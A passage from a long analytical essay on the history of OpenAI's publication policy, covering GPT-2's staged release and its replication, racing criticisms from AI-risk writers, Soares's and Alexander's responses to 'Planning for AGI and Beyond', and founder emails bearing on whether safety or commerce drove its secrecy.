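The two Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did have a working copy two months later. On 20 August, OpenAI described coordination between laboratories as "difficult, but possible" and noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy on 22 August.

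They modified the code that Zellers's group had published with Grover, kept most of its settings and collected their own web pages from links on Reddit. On most tests their model scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released two days earlier.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that training such a model with their code cost about $50,000. They had trained ten, which fits their total of $500,000, and the first was the best. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to copy, but that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had copied it, so many others could too. They also adopted Zellers's argument that such models help defenders detect generated text.

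The students were right that copying GPT-2 took little expertise, but they were less convincing about the money. One reader pointed out that "you can too" was true only of people with a spare $500,000. The students also claimed that others could do the same thing, which is the kind of excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, later told researchers to set aside. Leahy could have used the same excuse, but he had instead asked what would happen if everyone treated a laboratory's concerns as he had planned to.

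Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and received no reply, but they never consulted OpenAI's policy staff about releasing the model. It is unclear whether anyone presented Shlegeris's argument to them. They also had less reason than Leahy to find it persuasive. They wanted an open model that other researchers could study and compare with later ones, and a delay would have defeated that purpose.

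Their release greatly weakened the argument that withholding GPT-2 protected the public, and Salesforce's CTRL soon weakened it further. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 in November. The precedent argument still held in principle, because it had never depended on keeping GPT-2 out of circulation. But their release had shown that a few dissenters could end a delay that most people respected.

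Between May and September 2019, at least six groups outside OpenAI built models of roughly GPT-2's full size or larger. Leahy, Nvidia, Zellers's group, and a team from Facebook and Harvard initially withheld their largest models. The Brown students and Salesforce released theirs, and Zellers's group then released its largest model too, arguing that similar ones were already available. The unilateralist's curse works this way, though in this case it was doubtful that release did harm.

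Four of the six groups (Leahy, Zellers's team, the Brown students and Salesforce) had trained their models on Google's cloud computers. Google could probably have slowed all four by refusing to help. At least while models are expensive to train, it may be easier to get a few suppliers of computing power to respect a delay than to get every student and professor in the world to do so.

### Whether the precedent lasted

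The custom that Shlegeris wanted made some progress inside large companies. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether laboratories should check their papers for malicious uses before publication. They did not agree. But one manager had recently designed a major laboratory's review process, and he or she left keen to look into adding such a check.

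Over the following year, Facebook declined to publish the code for a poker-playing program that could have helped people cheat online. Google kept a chatbot's weights private, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not release a 17-billion-parameter language model. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to concern about generated text.

Shevlane could not interview the people responsible, so it is hard to tell how much they were influenced by OpenAI's example rather than by fear of bad press or ordinary commercial caution. He thought companies found restraint easier than universities did because companies have managers who can block a publication and staff whose job is to think about risk. If so, OpenAI's example was most effective where someone already had the power to enforce restraint.

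Leahy did not conclude that researchers should always keep models private. He later founded EleutherAI, which began as a hobby project during the pandemic, and in the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* he explained why it made its models public. This may be consistent with his position in 2019, when he agreed to respect other people's delays, since a researcher can do that and still publish work he considers safe. But the precedent was narrow, because it left each developer free to decide which models were dangerous.

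A more serious objection to the precedent is that a laboratory loses credibility when it warns about a model that turns out to be harmless. People who laughed at the warnings about GPT-2 might also ignore a warning about something worse. This objection is especially strong against Shlegeris's defence, because Shlegeris granted that the direct danger was small. A practice run doesn't weaken later warnings if everyone knows it is practice. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, but it also listed real dangers, and many newspaper readers noticed only the dangers.

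The companies' restraint in 2019 and 2020 suggests that OpenAI's warning did not immediately discredit caution. But it is little evidence of whether the public, or the researchers who had mocked OpenAI, would believe the next warning.

Clark later stressed how hard it is to time such a warning. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, by then at the rival laboratory Anthropic, compared the decision to a bet in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of being right about when.

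Good timing matters more as training gets cheaper. Willison also quoted Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI researcher, who calculated in January 2026 that training GPT-2 had originally cost about $43,000 and that he could now train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year on average. At that rate, it would have halved during the nine months that OpenAI held back the full model, and with each month of delay, more people who had never heard of the norm could have afforded to train such a model.

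## From 2020 to 2023, criticism moves from openness to racing

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. It kept the weights private and sold access to the model, citing both safety and commercial reasons. This eased AI-risk critics' worry that OpenAI would give dangerous technology to anyone who asked, but GPT-3 also made OpenAI one of the leaders in AI capabilities. Over the next three years, the critics complained less about what OpenAI gave away and more about how fast it was developing AI.

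### Good intentions and GPT-3

In August 2020 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Friends had been asking the user the same question, usually after a conversation about GPT-3 and how much OpenAI was investing in making AI more capable. By asking about unintentional harm, the user set aside whether OpenAI was sincere, which had been a large part of the argument about GPT-2.

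Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had once worked at MIRI, gave the most detailed answer. He thought OpenAI had improved in several important ways. It had once aimed to spread access to AI widely but now aimed to spread the benefits, and he suspected that widespread access would make things worse. He wrote that the "Open" in its name no longer really fitted, but that on his view of how to avoid a catastrophe "this seems good instead of bad". Openness advocates had mocked the same change by calling the laboratory "ClosedAI".

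Vaniver was much less sure about OpenAI's overall effect. He believed that a larger share of its technical staff worked on risk than at DeepMind, but a smaller one than at MIRI, and he didn't know whether that share was large enough. He thought OpenAI mattered mainly through the people it hired, and he used two scientists from the Mega Man video games to explain why. Dr. Light's research makes the world safer and Dr. Wily's makes it more dangerous, so giving Dr. Wily a bigger computer does harm unless he would have got one elsewhere anyway. In Vaniver's view, many real researchers are like neither. They like technical problems, don't much mind if a manager delays a release, and pick up their opinions about AI from the people they eat lunch with. He therefore advised people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI.

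The questioner agreed that the lunches were probably the clearest point in OpenAI's favour, but said that GPT-3 was also really cool, and that a student who saw it might go to work on capabilities without thinking much about safety. Another commenter said that hiring Dr. Wily would help OpenAI in a race but also make it more likely to enter one.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, was more worried about speed. OpenAI seemed to him to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and he thought this was an obvious reason to expect it to do harm. He also expected to disagree with its leaders about what the alignment problem was, which was enough to make him pessimistic. Yet he was "quite impressed" with how OpenAI had handled releases and with its decision to cap investors' profits. In both cases he thought it had acted against its short-term interests for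 the good of humanity.

Pace believed the staged release was a sincere sacrifice but still feared that OpenAI would make the world more dangerous. He was generous in his reading of the profit cap, which was a sacrifice only compared with an ordinary company, since OpenAI had been a non-profit before it created a company that could make money. Another answer made that comparison explicitly, arguing that OpenAI reduced the risk of misuse because a company with no cap would probably have developed transformative AI first if OpenAI hadn't existed.

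One defense of the scaling itself was that training very large models early divides progress into smaller steps that everyone can see. If researchers first solved all the hard design problems, the last step to superhuman AI would take only money and could come with little warning. This argument directly addresses Alexander's fear of a sudden jump, but the warning helps only if people use it, and early scaling does nothing to slow the race.

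Nobody in the thread could settle the question, because it depended on what would have happened without OpenAI. The questioner imagined a world in which OpenAI didn't exist but its researchers did. There, the safety researchers might have found other funding, or a less careful laboratory might have built GPT-3. Vaniver added that the people who knew most about OpenAI also had to be most careful about what they said. It is much harder to name three researchers who make the world more dangerous than three who make it safer.

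### "The damage is done"

By 2021 several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers had left, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, and so had Clark. Some of them founded Anthropic. That year Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and he blamed it for ruining an emerging spirit of cooperation on AI. According to a LessWrong commenter, he was also repeating Alexander's old point that giving everyone an AI before anyone can control it would kill everyone.

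A LessWrong user who had read the tweet asked what this cooperation had been and whether people should discuss such things in public. Lincoln Quirk opposed public discussion because he thought it would change nothing and could start a culture war. Anna Salamon disagreed, saying she had once acted as though a benevolent conspiracy knew which conversations would help, but now believed in it less. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years agreed with her, but said the subject had caused them discomfort and anxiety "countless times".

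One commenter in the thread argued in detail that OpenAI had done harm. The commenter said it had spread the idea that AI researchers should share everything, including the weights, which would put pressure to publish on laboratories that wanted to go slowly near the end. It had also created a second world-leading laboratory, and two are much harder to coordinate than one. Finally, the commenter said, OpenAI had made public the methods behind GPT and the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These discoveries would encourage investors and attract more competitors.

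A reader who favoured free and open models found the first charge ironic, since OpenAI seemed to release nothing publicly any more except marketing. The commenter agreed about OpenAI's current behaviour but replied that "the damage is done", arguing that more people now believed in open AI than otherwise would have, and that new competitors had entered the race because of what OpenAI had published.

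This is a fair point about the methods, since nobody can unpublish them. It is weaker about the ideal of sharing, because the researchers who attacked OpenAI over GPT-2 already took sharing for granted, so OpenAI can hardly have been the main source of that custom. The commenter also conceded that other laboratories would probably have appeared and made the same discoveries later. When somebody asked whether the "AI-arms-race-o'meter" that OpenAI had supposedly pushed up was a real measurement, the commenter knew of nobody who was tracking it.

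Others doubted the account of the race. One reader noted that humans barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and thought cooperation on AI would be much harder because the technology is cheap and moves fast. Another asked why GPT-3 was a worse escalation than DeepMind's AlphaGo had been in 2016. The commenter who had made the case against OpenAI partly agreed, saying it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On this view, as in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the harm comes from adding a competitor, whatever that competitor is like.

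When someone wrote that releasing GPT-3 had appreciably raised the odds of doomsday, another reader argued that GPT-3 had given people more time between knowing what AGI would look like and having it. DeepMind had far more money than OpenAI, the reader said, and could have scaled up language models sooner if it had been the first to discover that they keep improving with size.

Another defence reversed the old argument by claiming that openness would let laboratories slow down. A laboratory whose rivals always publish knows it is at most some weeks or months behind, so it can risk stopping to work on alignment. If the rivals are secretive, it has to assume the worst. The reader who argued this compared publication to the inspections in the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, and thought trust had to build up years before it was needed. OpenAI's critic agreed that the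 leading laboratories should share information near the end, but only with each other, because publishing it would create many more contenders. Sharing it privately would keep most of the reassurance without helping Dr. Amoral, though the laboratories would have to trust each other enough to begin.

In the same year, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, asked readers why they weren't freaking out about OpenAI. The writer pointed to the departures and to Altman's remark that OpenAI was directed more at making a good event happen than at preventing a bad one. The writer suggested that readers who were really worried might stop funding OpenAI and stop advertising its non-safety jobs. They might even organise Microsoft's employees against supplying it with computing power, or get other laboratories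 to refuse to hire people who stayed in those non-safety jobs after January 2022. The writer did not endorse any of these steps, but asked why nobody else did.

All of these measures would have slowed OpenAI down or isolated it, and none concerned openness. Someone would want such measures if they thought the main problem was OpenAI's speed.

The post also raised a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI risk was to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander Berger, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had recently repeated the suggestion. He said that few people had grappled with it, but did not say that Nielsen was right.

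A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 replied that people who knew OpenAI from the inside and thought badly of it felt unable to speak freely, partly because many now worked for competitors. If that was common, much of the public criticism came from people who knew OpenAI less well.

### Soares comments on a draft

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Altman published the statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, after showing Soares a draft. Soares later published his comments on the draft, with blunter versions of many of them, because he worried that his politeness had made large disagreements look small.

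Soares liked much of what Altman had written. Where Altman said that some people considered the risks of AGI fictitious but OpenAI would operate as if they were existential, Soares commented "hooray". He called the stop-and-assist pledge "really cool" and also praised the cap on shareholders' returns.

Soares still objected to openness. Altman wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely and fairly shared. Soares agreed about the benefits, but he expected early AGIs to be powerful enough to overcome the rest of the world, so giving everyone access sounded to him like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He thought access should become widespread only after the acute danger had passed. He also favoured developers openly announcing that they now worked behind closed doors because the world would not use their research wisely. Altman left the sentence about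 access unchanged, so five years after dropping the promise of access from its Charter, OpenAI was making it again, at least as an aspiration.

Soares disagreed most with iterative deployment, OpenAI's strategy of releasing successive systems and learning from their use. Altman argued that this would help people avoid having only one chance to get AGI right. Soares expected them to have only one chance anyway, because he thought AI would change sharply at some point, however many weaker systems had come before. What people learned from a chatbot might not apply to a system that could defeat them. He suspected that the strategy was a rationalisation for "the fun/cool work of pushing the capabilities envelope", which he considered bad for everyone.

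Altman had also written that OpenAI often had to make progress on safety and capabilities together, since its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares agreed that the two were often connected, but replied that if work on capabilities stopped that day, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on, such as learning how existing models work inside. He wrote that "we die" if the two keep advancing at anything like the current ratio.

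Altman revised the text to say that iterative deployment would "minimize" scenarios with only one chance, rather than "avoid" them. He also added that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress. Soares thought the edits mostly made room for views like his, without changing what Altman believed about the important disagreements.

Soares hoped that such public statements would make OpenAI more likely to act on them. But he wrote that actions were what ultimately mattered, and that OpenAI currently looked likely to fall short of its admirable phrases and "get everyone killed". He could admire the pledge and still say this because the pledge would apply only late in the race, and he thought OpenAI was already doing harm.

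### Burning timeline

In March, Alexander (2023) judged the same statement in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. The imagined promise is thoughtful and detailed, and the company has clearly listened. But it doesn't regret its past, and it plans to keep drilling until a later date of its own choosing.

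One obvious weakness of the comparison is that every extra half-degree of warming does damage, whereas GPT-3 hurt nobody. An AI company might therefore reasonably be relaxed now and careful later. Alexander replied that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they speed up the field and leave alignment researchers less time before AI becomes dangerous. Over the previous year, the forecast for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from around 2043 to 2031, which cut the time researchers had left from about twenty years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and one of his readers doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than a year.

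Alexander also thought OpenAI's conduct did not fit its argument for gradual change. A company that wanted society to adapt would wait to release each new system until people had adjusted to the last one and researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. One reader objected that society has not fully adapted to cars or processed food either, so the wait would never end. That is a good objection to waiting for full adjustment, but not to waiting longer than three months, as OpenAI had done when it spent nine months releasing the four sizes of GPT-2.

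In 2015 Alexander had written almost entirely about the danger of giving AI away. In 2023 he wrote that people worried about alignment had wanted to avoid a race, let DeepMind go slowly and limit the hype, and that Musk had "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. He did not complain about openness. His new charge is Hoffman's argument in stronger language, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2015 guess that OpenAI's founders were careful people responding to a race that had already begun.

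The change of emphasis makes sense because withholding models and methods addresses the concerns about openness but does not prevent racing. It can keep them from Dr. Amoral and protect a leader's margin, but OpenAI can still advance as fast as it likes. OpenAI can spend what it earns from a closed model on building a larger one, and rivals who see the product can raise money to compete without reading any of its papers.

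Bostrom's example shows why a lead isn't enough. A secretive leader that stays twelve months ahead has time for the eight months of final safety work if researchers have already solved the more basic problems. But if those problems take fifteen years to solve and the race produces AGI in eight years, a one-year lead makes up little of the seven-year shortfall.

### Whether a cautious leader is worth a faster race

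OpenAI's defenders usually argued that somebody would build AGI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. One reader of Alexander's essay argued that OpenAI could not stop its competitors by slowing down, and that a headlong rush towards AGI should include at least one laboratory that cared about alignment. In a LessWrong discussion about why OpenAI's leaders would build something they considered dangerous, one commenter described a common view that better hardware and research elsewhere caused most of the acceleration, and that who built AI, and how, mattered much more than whether it arrived somewhat earlier.

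Alexander admitted that he had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, but he reconstructed a more careful version of this defence. In his version, the good developers are two years ahead. Pausing now would give researchers two more years to stop language models from saying rude things. Researchers would learn far more if the developers kept their lead and paused just before AI became dangerous, because they could then spend the two years working with systems that could invent superweapons. On this argument, the good developers should go at full speed now.

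He also argued that fast research now might use up the easy improvements, leaving later progress dependent on enormous computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. A system slightly smarter than people would then find it harder to make itself vastly smarter. He added that faster progress might lead to an early, frightening accident that persuades governments and laboratories to cooperate while they still have years to do so.

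The tradeoff can be written down roughly. Let b be the years of early research that racing costs, and L the length in years of the pause it makes possible later. Let v be the value of a late year compared with an early one, and p the chance that the leader really gets a lead, keeps it and spends it on safety. Racing is worthwhile if

p × v × L > b

If the plan has an even chance of securing a two-year pause and racing loses one early year, the plan is worthwhile when a late year is worth more than one early year. If racing loses all twelve years by which the Metaculus forecast moved, a late year has to be worth more than twelve early years. People who disagree only about how much OpenAI sped up the field can therefore reach opposite conclusions about it.

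Alexander attacked the other terms. He argued that leads had not lasted, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of GPT, and small start-ups soon matched DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He wrongly dated DeepMind's hopes of a lead to 2008, before the company existed, but his recent examples are stronger. The alignment researchers he had talked to already had plenty to do with current models, so he thought a late year might not be worth so much more than an early one. The plan also depended on companies racing at first and becoming "model citizens" later, when their lead would be most profitable.

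Anthropic's place on his list is a problem for the idea of a cautious leader. People who had worked on safety at OpenAI left and founded Anthropic, which soon had a comparable model. If each careful group thinks it should lead, the number of competitors grows even when all of them are sincere.

Alexander also considered the simpler explanation that OpenAI was a normal company publishing nice statements to deflect criticism. He quoted the writer Brian Chau, who thought companies call their own products dangerous to make them sound exciting. People had suspected much the same about GPT-2. Alexander was not sure this was too cynical. He and his friends were still shaken by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose likeable founder had also written well about doing good.

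His advice was milder than his diagnosis. He thought critics should thank OpenAI, help it make its promises firmer, and keep preparing for it to betray them. He called the stop-and-assist pledge "a great start" but asked who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, what counted as AGI, and when the odds of success passed one half. He suggested that OpenAI could publish definite triggers in advance so that nobody could change them later. He set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

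*[Linkpost] Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Geoffrey Miller went further in a reply, saying that effective altruists might have to set aside their close ties to the industry and that they should treat OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies as the real existential risks.

Not everyone who worried about AI risk agreed. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) called for less vilification of OpenAI and viewed the company favorably on balance. It credited OpenAI's public testimony, especially to Congress, with helping people face the danger, and it praised the Charter for putting "tremendous pressure" on the company from its own staff and the public. Alexander likewise thought the public could enforce some of OpenAI's promises, whether or not OpenAI had meant them. But staff and the public can apply that pressure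 only where they can tell that OpenAI has broken its word, and the Charter set no limit on how fast OpenAI could develop AI.

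## Why OpenAI published less

By 2023 OpenAI was withholding much of what AI-risk critics had once feared it would release. The critics may have persuaded it. Its founders may also have always meant to close their research once the work became important, or may have wanted to keep valuable technology from competitors. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

If the critics persuaded OpenAI, we would expect its leaders to have changed their minds in private after meeting the critics' arguments. We would also expect OpenAI to have then withheld mainly what a careless developer could use to build a stronger system, even when secrecy cost it money. If the founders had planned to publish less, we would expect them to have discussed it before anyone criticised them, and not to have been surprised by the criticism. If the motive was commercial, we would expect OpenAI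 to have become more secretive as it began to sell its models, to have guarded details that were harmless but valuable, and to have been willing to publish again whenever this would hurt a rival more than itself.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's stated reasons changed a good deal between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

| Model | What OpenAI withheld | What it released | Reasons it gave at the time |
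|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The larger models' weights, for up to nine months; the training code | A paper and, in the end, all the weights | Misuse, such as fake news and spam |
| GPT-3 (2020) | The weights | A detailed paper and paid access | Income for research, the difficulty of running so large a model, control over misuse |
| GPT-4 (2023) | The weights, size, training data and training method | Paid access and a report on its abilities | Competition and safety |
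| gpt-oss (August 2025) | The training data and methods | The weights of two models | For the release: wide access, and a free American model for others to build on |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The most powerful cyber features, from all but a small group of testers | Access to the rest of the model | A "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk |

OpenAI announced its paid interface in June 2020. Customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's reply, so they never receive the weights. OpenAI's point about misuse was sound, because it can cut off an abusive customer but could not stop someone who had already downloaded GPT-2. OpenAI still published a long paper describing GPT-3's size and design, and a rival could learn the method from it.

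In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge the day after the launch that competition was the stronger reason for the moment, though he expected safety to matter more later. Musk claimed in his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI that the secrecy was commercial and had nothing to do with safety, according to The Decoder.

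In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model but published the method behind it. It began withholding the method only once it had a product to protect. Someone following Bostrom's argument would have withheld the method first, because a developer loses its lead when rivals learn its algorithms.

The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first language models with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI published their weights but not its methods, the reverse of what it had done in 2019. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) reported that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components, so that competitors would learn nothing about its best models. Goldman considered the release a strategic response to open models from competitors, especially Chinese ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap open model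 in January 2025. Willison recorded that soon afterwards Altman told Reddit users he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority.

Someone persuaded by Alexander would hardly have put it that way. They might have accepted the release itself, since a laboratory can publish a weaker model and still keep its strongest one from Dr. Amoral. But OpenAI gave away something its competitors were already giving away and withheld what those competitors could have learned from, as the commercial explanation predicts.

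Commercial interest explains the restrictions on Astra less well. *Path to Astra* (2026) classes the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Customers would presumably have paid for help with them, so the restriction costs OpenAI revenue, although a serious attack carried out with Astra might have cost it much more.

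### An answer within the hour

The best evidence about OpenAI's early intentions is an email exchange from 2 January 2016, three weeks after the organization launched. Someone whose name is blacked out in the published version warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces the message with its link to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published sixteen days earlier, so it is clear which article the founders were discussing.

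Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes, and Sutskever answered 48 minutes later. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly, describing the person to fear as "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware", and did not dispute any of it. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he thought sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

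The critics' argument reached OpenAI's leaders very early, and at least one of them understood it. It is harder to tell whether it changed their minds. Sutskever did not write that Alexander had convinced him, and the two leaders would probably have needed more than an hour to reverse a founding principle. They seem to have been stating a view they already held. They may also have read the essay in December, as the sender assumed, and already discussed it.

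Altman's proposals to Musk for limiting releases came before Alexander's essay. This only partly supports the idea that the founders planned to publish less, because a laboratory whose board had to approve dangerous releases could still publish nearly everything. Sutskever expected OpenAI to publish less in general. Alexander's essay may have helped turn the exception for dangerous releases into this broader retreat from publishing, though nothing in the emails shows that it did.

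AI-risk critics may also have helped shape the founders' plan for secrecy. A LessWrong commenter on the emails pointed out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, and had each met him at least once in 2015. If Bostrom influenced the plan, it is hard to separate the critics' persuasion from the founders' own planning as reasons OpenAI published less.

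Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because in 2016 he had already expected the sharing to end, though he had called it the right strategy until then.

### Openness as a way to hire

Other founders besides Sutskever connected openness with recruitment. In November 2015 Brockman wrote to Musk that the launch announcement mainly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In the same email he drafted an opening that promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible. OpenAI paid less than Google, but it could offer researchers the freedom to publish, which many of them valued.

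OpenAI published Sutskever's email in March 2024, in a post defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. In the body of the post, OpenAI (2024) quoted the line about being less open but left out the clause about recruitment that came right after it. Journalists noticed the clause anyway, and Big Technology's *After Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic.

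That goes a little too far, because Musk and Altman also wanted to prevent a few people from controlling AI, and they told each other so in private, where they had nobody to recruit. In April 2016, three months after his "Yup", Musk told an aide that he had helped create OpenAI to make sure that AI's power was widely distributed. He could believe this and still agree to stop publishing, if he thought the public would get the benefits some other way. But the early openness is hard to describe as a principle that OpenAI later gave up, because in the emails Sutskever had treated it as useful for a certain period, and Musk had agreed.

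Outsiders heard part of this at the time. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft. Brockman and Karpathy were saying the same in public that winter, so OpenAI did not simply hide its intentions until the Charter. But Brockman gave only the safety reason in his draft. Researchers who joined because they expected to publish have more reason to complain about this than AI-risk critics do, since nobody told them that OpenAI was using that expectation to recruit them.

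OpenAI's later explanations of its name deserve some caution. During the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the judge warned the company not to take inconsistent positions in front of her. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026), OpenAI seemed to suggest that "Open" had not referred to open source, which might conflict with its account in another case. Sutskever's email is better evidence than either account because he wrote it eight years before OpenAI needed it in court.

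### When the dangerous party is a competitor

Sutskever's condition about hardware means that considerably fewer people could pose the danger than in the scenario Alexander had imagined, where anyone might download Dr. Good's design. In 2016 only a few rich organisations had overwhelming amounts of hardware, and OpenAI was competing with most of them.

Its founders also thought at least one of these competitors was dangerous. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". People who believed this could withhold research from DeepMind both to protect the world and to protect OpenAI's position, and might not have known which reason mattered more to them.

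Karpathy combined the two reasons in January 2018, when he was working for Musk at Tesla. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. If it kept doing research in the open, he argued, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and immediately use it on far more computers. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right.

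Ten weeks later OpenAI published the Charter, giving only safety and security as its reasons for expecting to publish less. The email shows that its leaders had also just read a competitive reason to publish less, but not that they acted on it. OpenAI did not follow Karpathy's main recommendation, which was to attach itself to Tesla. His argument is close to Bostrom's, since both thought that when everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power gains.

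Sutskever had expected to share less as AGI came closer, and by 2018 people at OpenAI thought it was coming closer. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. He also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years. His forecasts were much too optimistic, but he could still have acted on them sincerely. Two weeks after the Charter appeared, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote that rapid progress by a program that played the video game Dota had made staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

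Commercial pressure grew in the same period. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's capped-profit company. In it, OpenAI wrote that it needed to raise many billions of dollars, and that it could build the most value by focusing on new technology rather than commercial products. It said it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI, though it allowed for some licensing in the meantime. Fifteen months later, it was selling access to GPT-3.

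Musk's lawyers argued that investors had wanted this from the start. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quoted a filing in which they said that a Microsoft executive had described OpenAI's new structure in November 2018 as a vehicle for "monetizing" its intellectual property. Microsoft then supposedly limited its first investment to $1 billion, hoping the smaller sum would push OpenAI to commercialise. By 2021 Microsoft had the right to sell products based on any OpenAI model short of AGI. The lawyers chose their quotations to win a case. But an investor who has paid for the right to sell a model has an obvious interest in keeping it private, and after 2020 OpenAI could not have published its best weights without giving away what Microsoft had bought.

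Commercial interest therefore explains the secrecy around GPT-3 and GPT-4 much better than it explains the staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full within nine months. It explains the Charter better than GPT-2 but less well than the later models. In early 2018 OpenAI had nothing to sell, but its leaders were already looking for far more money than donors were likely to give.

When *OpenAI Email Archives* appeared on LessWrong, readers mostly discussed who had wanted control of OpenAI and whether its founding had started a race. The founders' emails did not revive the old argument about openness among AI-risk critics. One reader thought that Musk had "dramatically" heated up a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. Another concluded that people who expect AI to arrive anyway should still refuse to hasten it, and thought that the founders had made things much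 worse by trying to steer the race from inside. A third was troubled by the founders' original wish to make AI an extension of individual human wills, since it would also extend the will of a sadist. None of these readers seems to have mentioned that Sutskever had accepted Alexander's argument when OpenAI was three weeks old, perhaps because by the time they read the emails they blamed OpenAI mainly for racing.

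### A plan to publish in order to discourage rivals

In 2022 OpenAI's leaders considered becoming more open again because they were worried about Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, had weights that anyone could download. On 1 October Altman emailed the board, proposing that OpenAI create a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and release it soon, before Stability or someone else did. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing models of similar power, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage that July.

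This is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw openness as a competitive tool. Two years earlier OpenAI had kept GPT-3 private partly to control misuse, and it could not have stopped someone who downloaded the proposed model from misusing it. Altman did not mention this risk in the passage Willison reproduced. He had some excuse, because the research project BigScience had already published BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3, so another such model would have added less danger.

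An AI-risk critic could see some merit in the proposal, because a smaller group of rivals would be less likely to include a reckless one. If each rival had a one-in-ten chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless rival would fall from 65 per cent with ten rivals to 41 per cent with five. Both a laboratory that sincerely feared a race and a company that only wanted to protect its market might want to make it harder for new competitors to raise money, and Altman offered the board no safety argument in the quoted lines.

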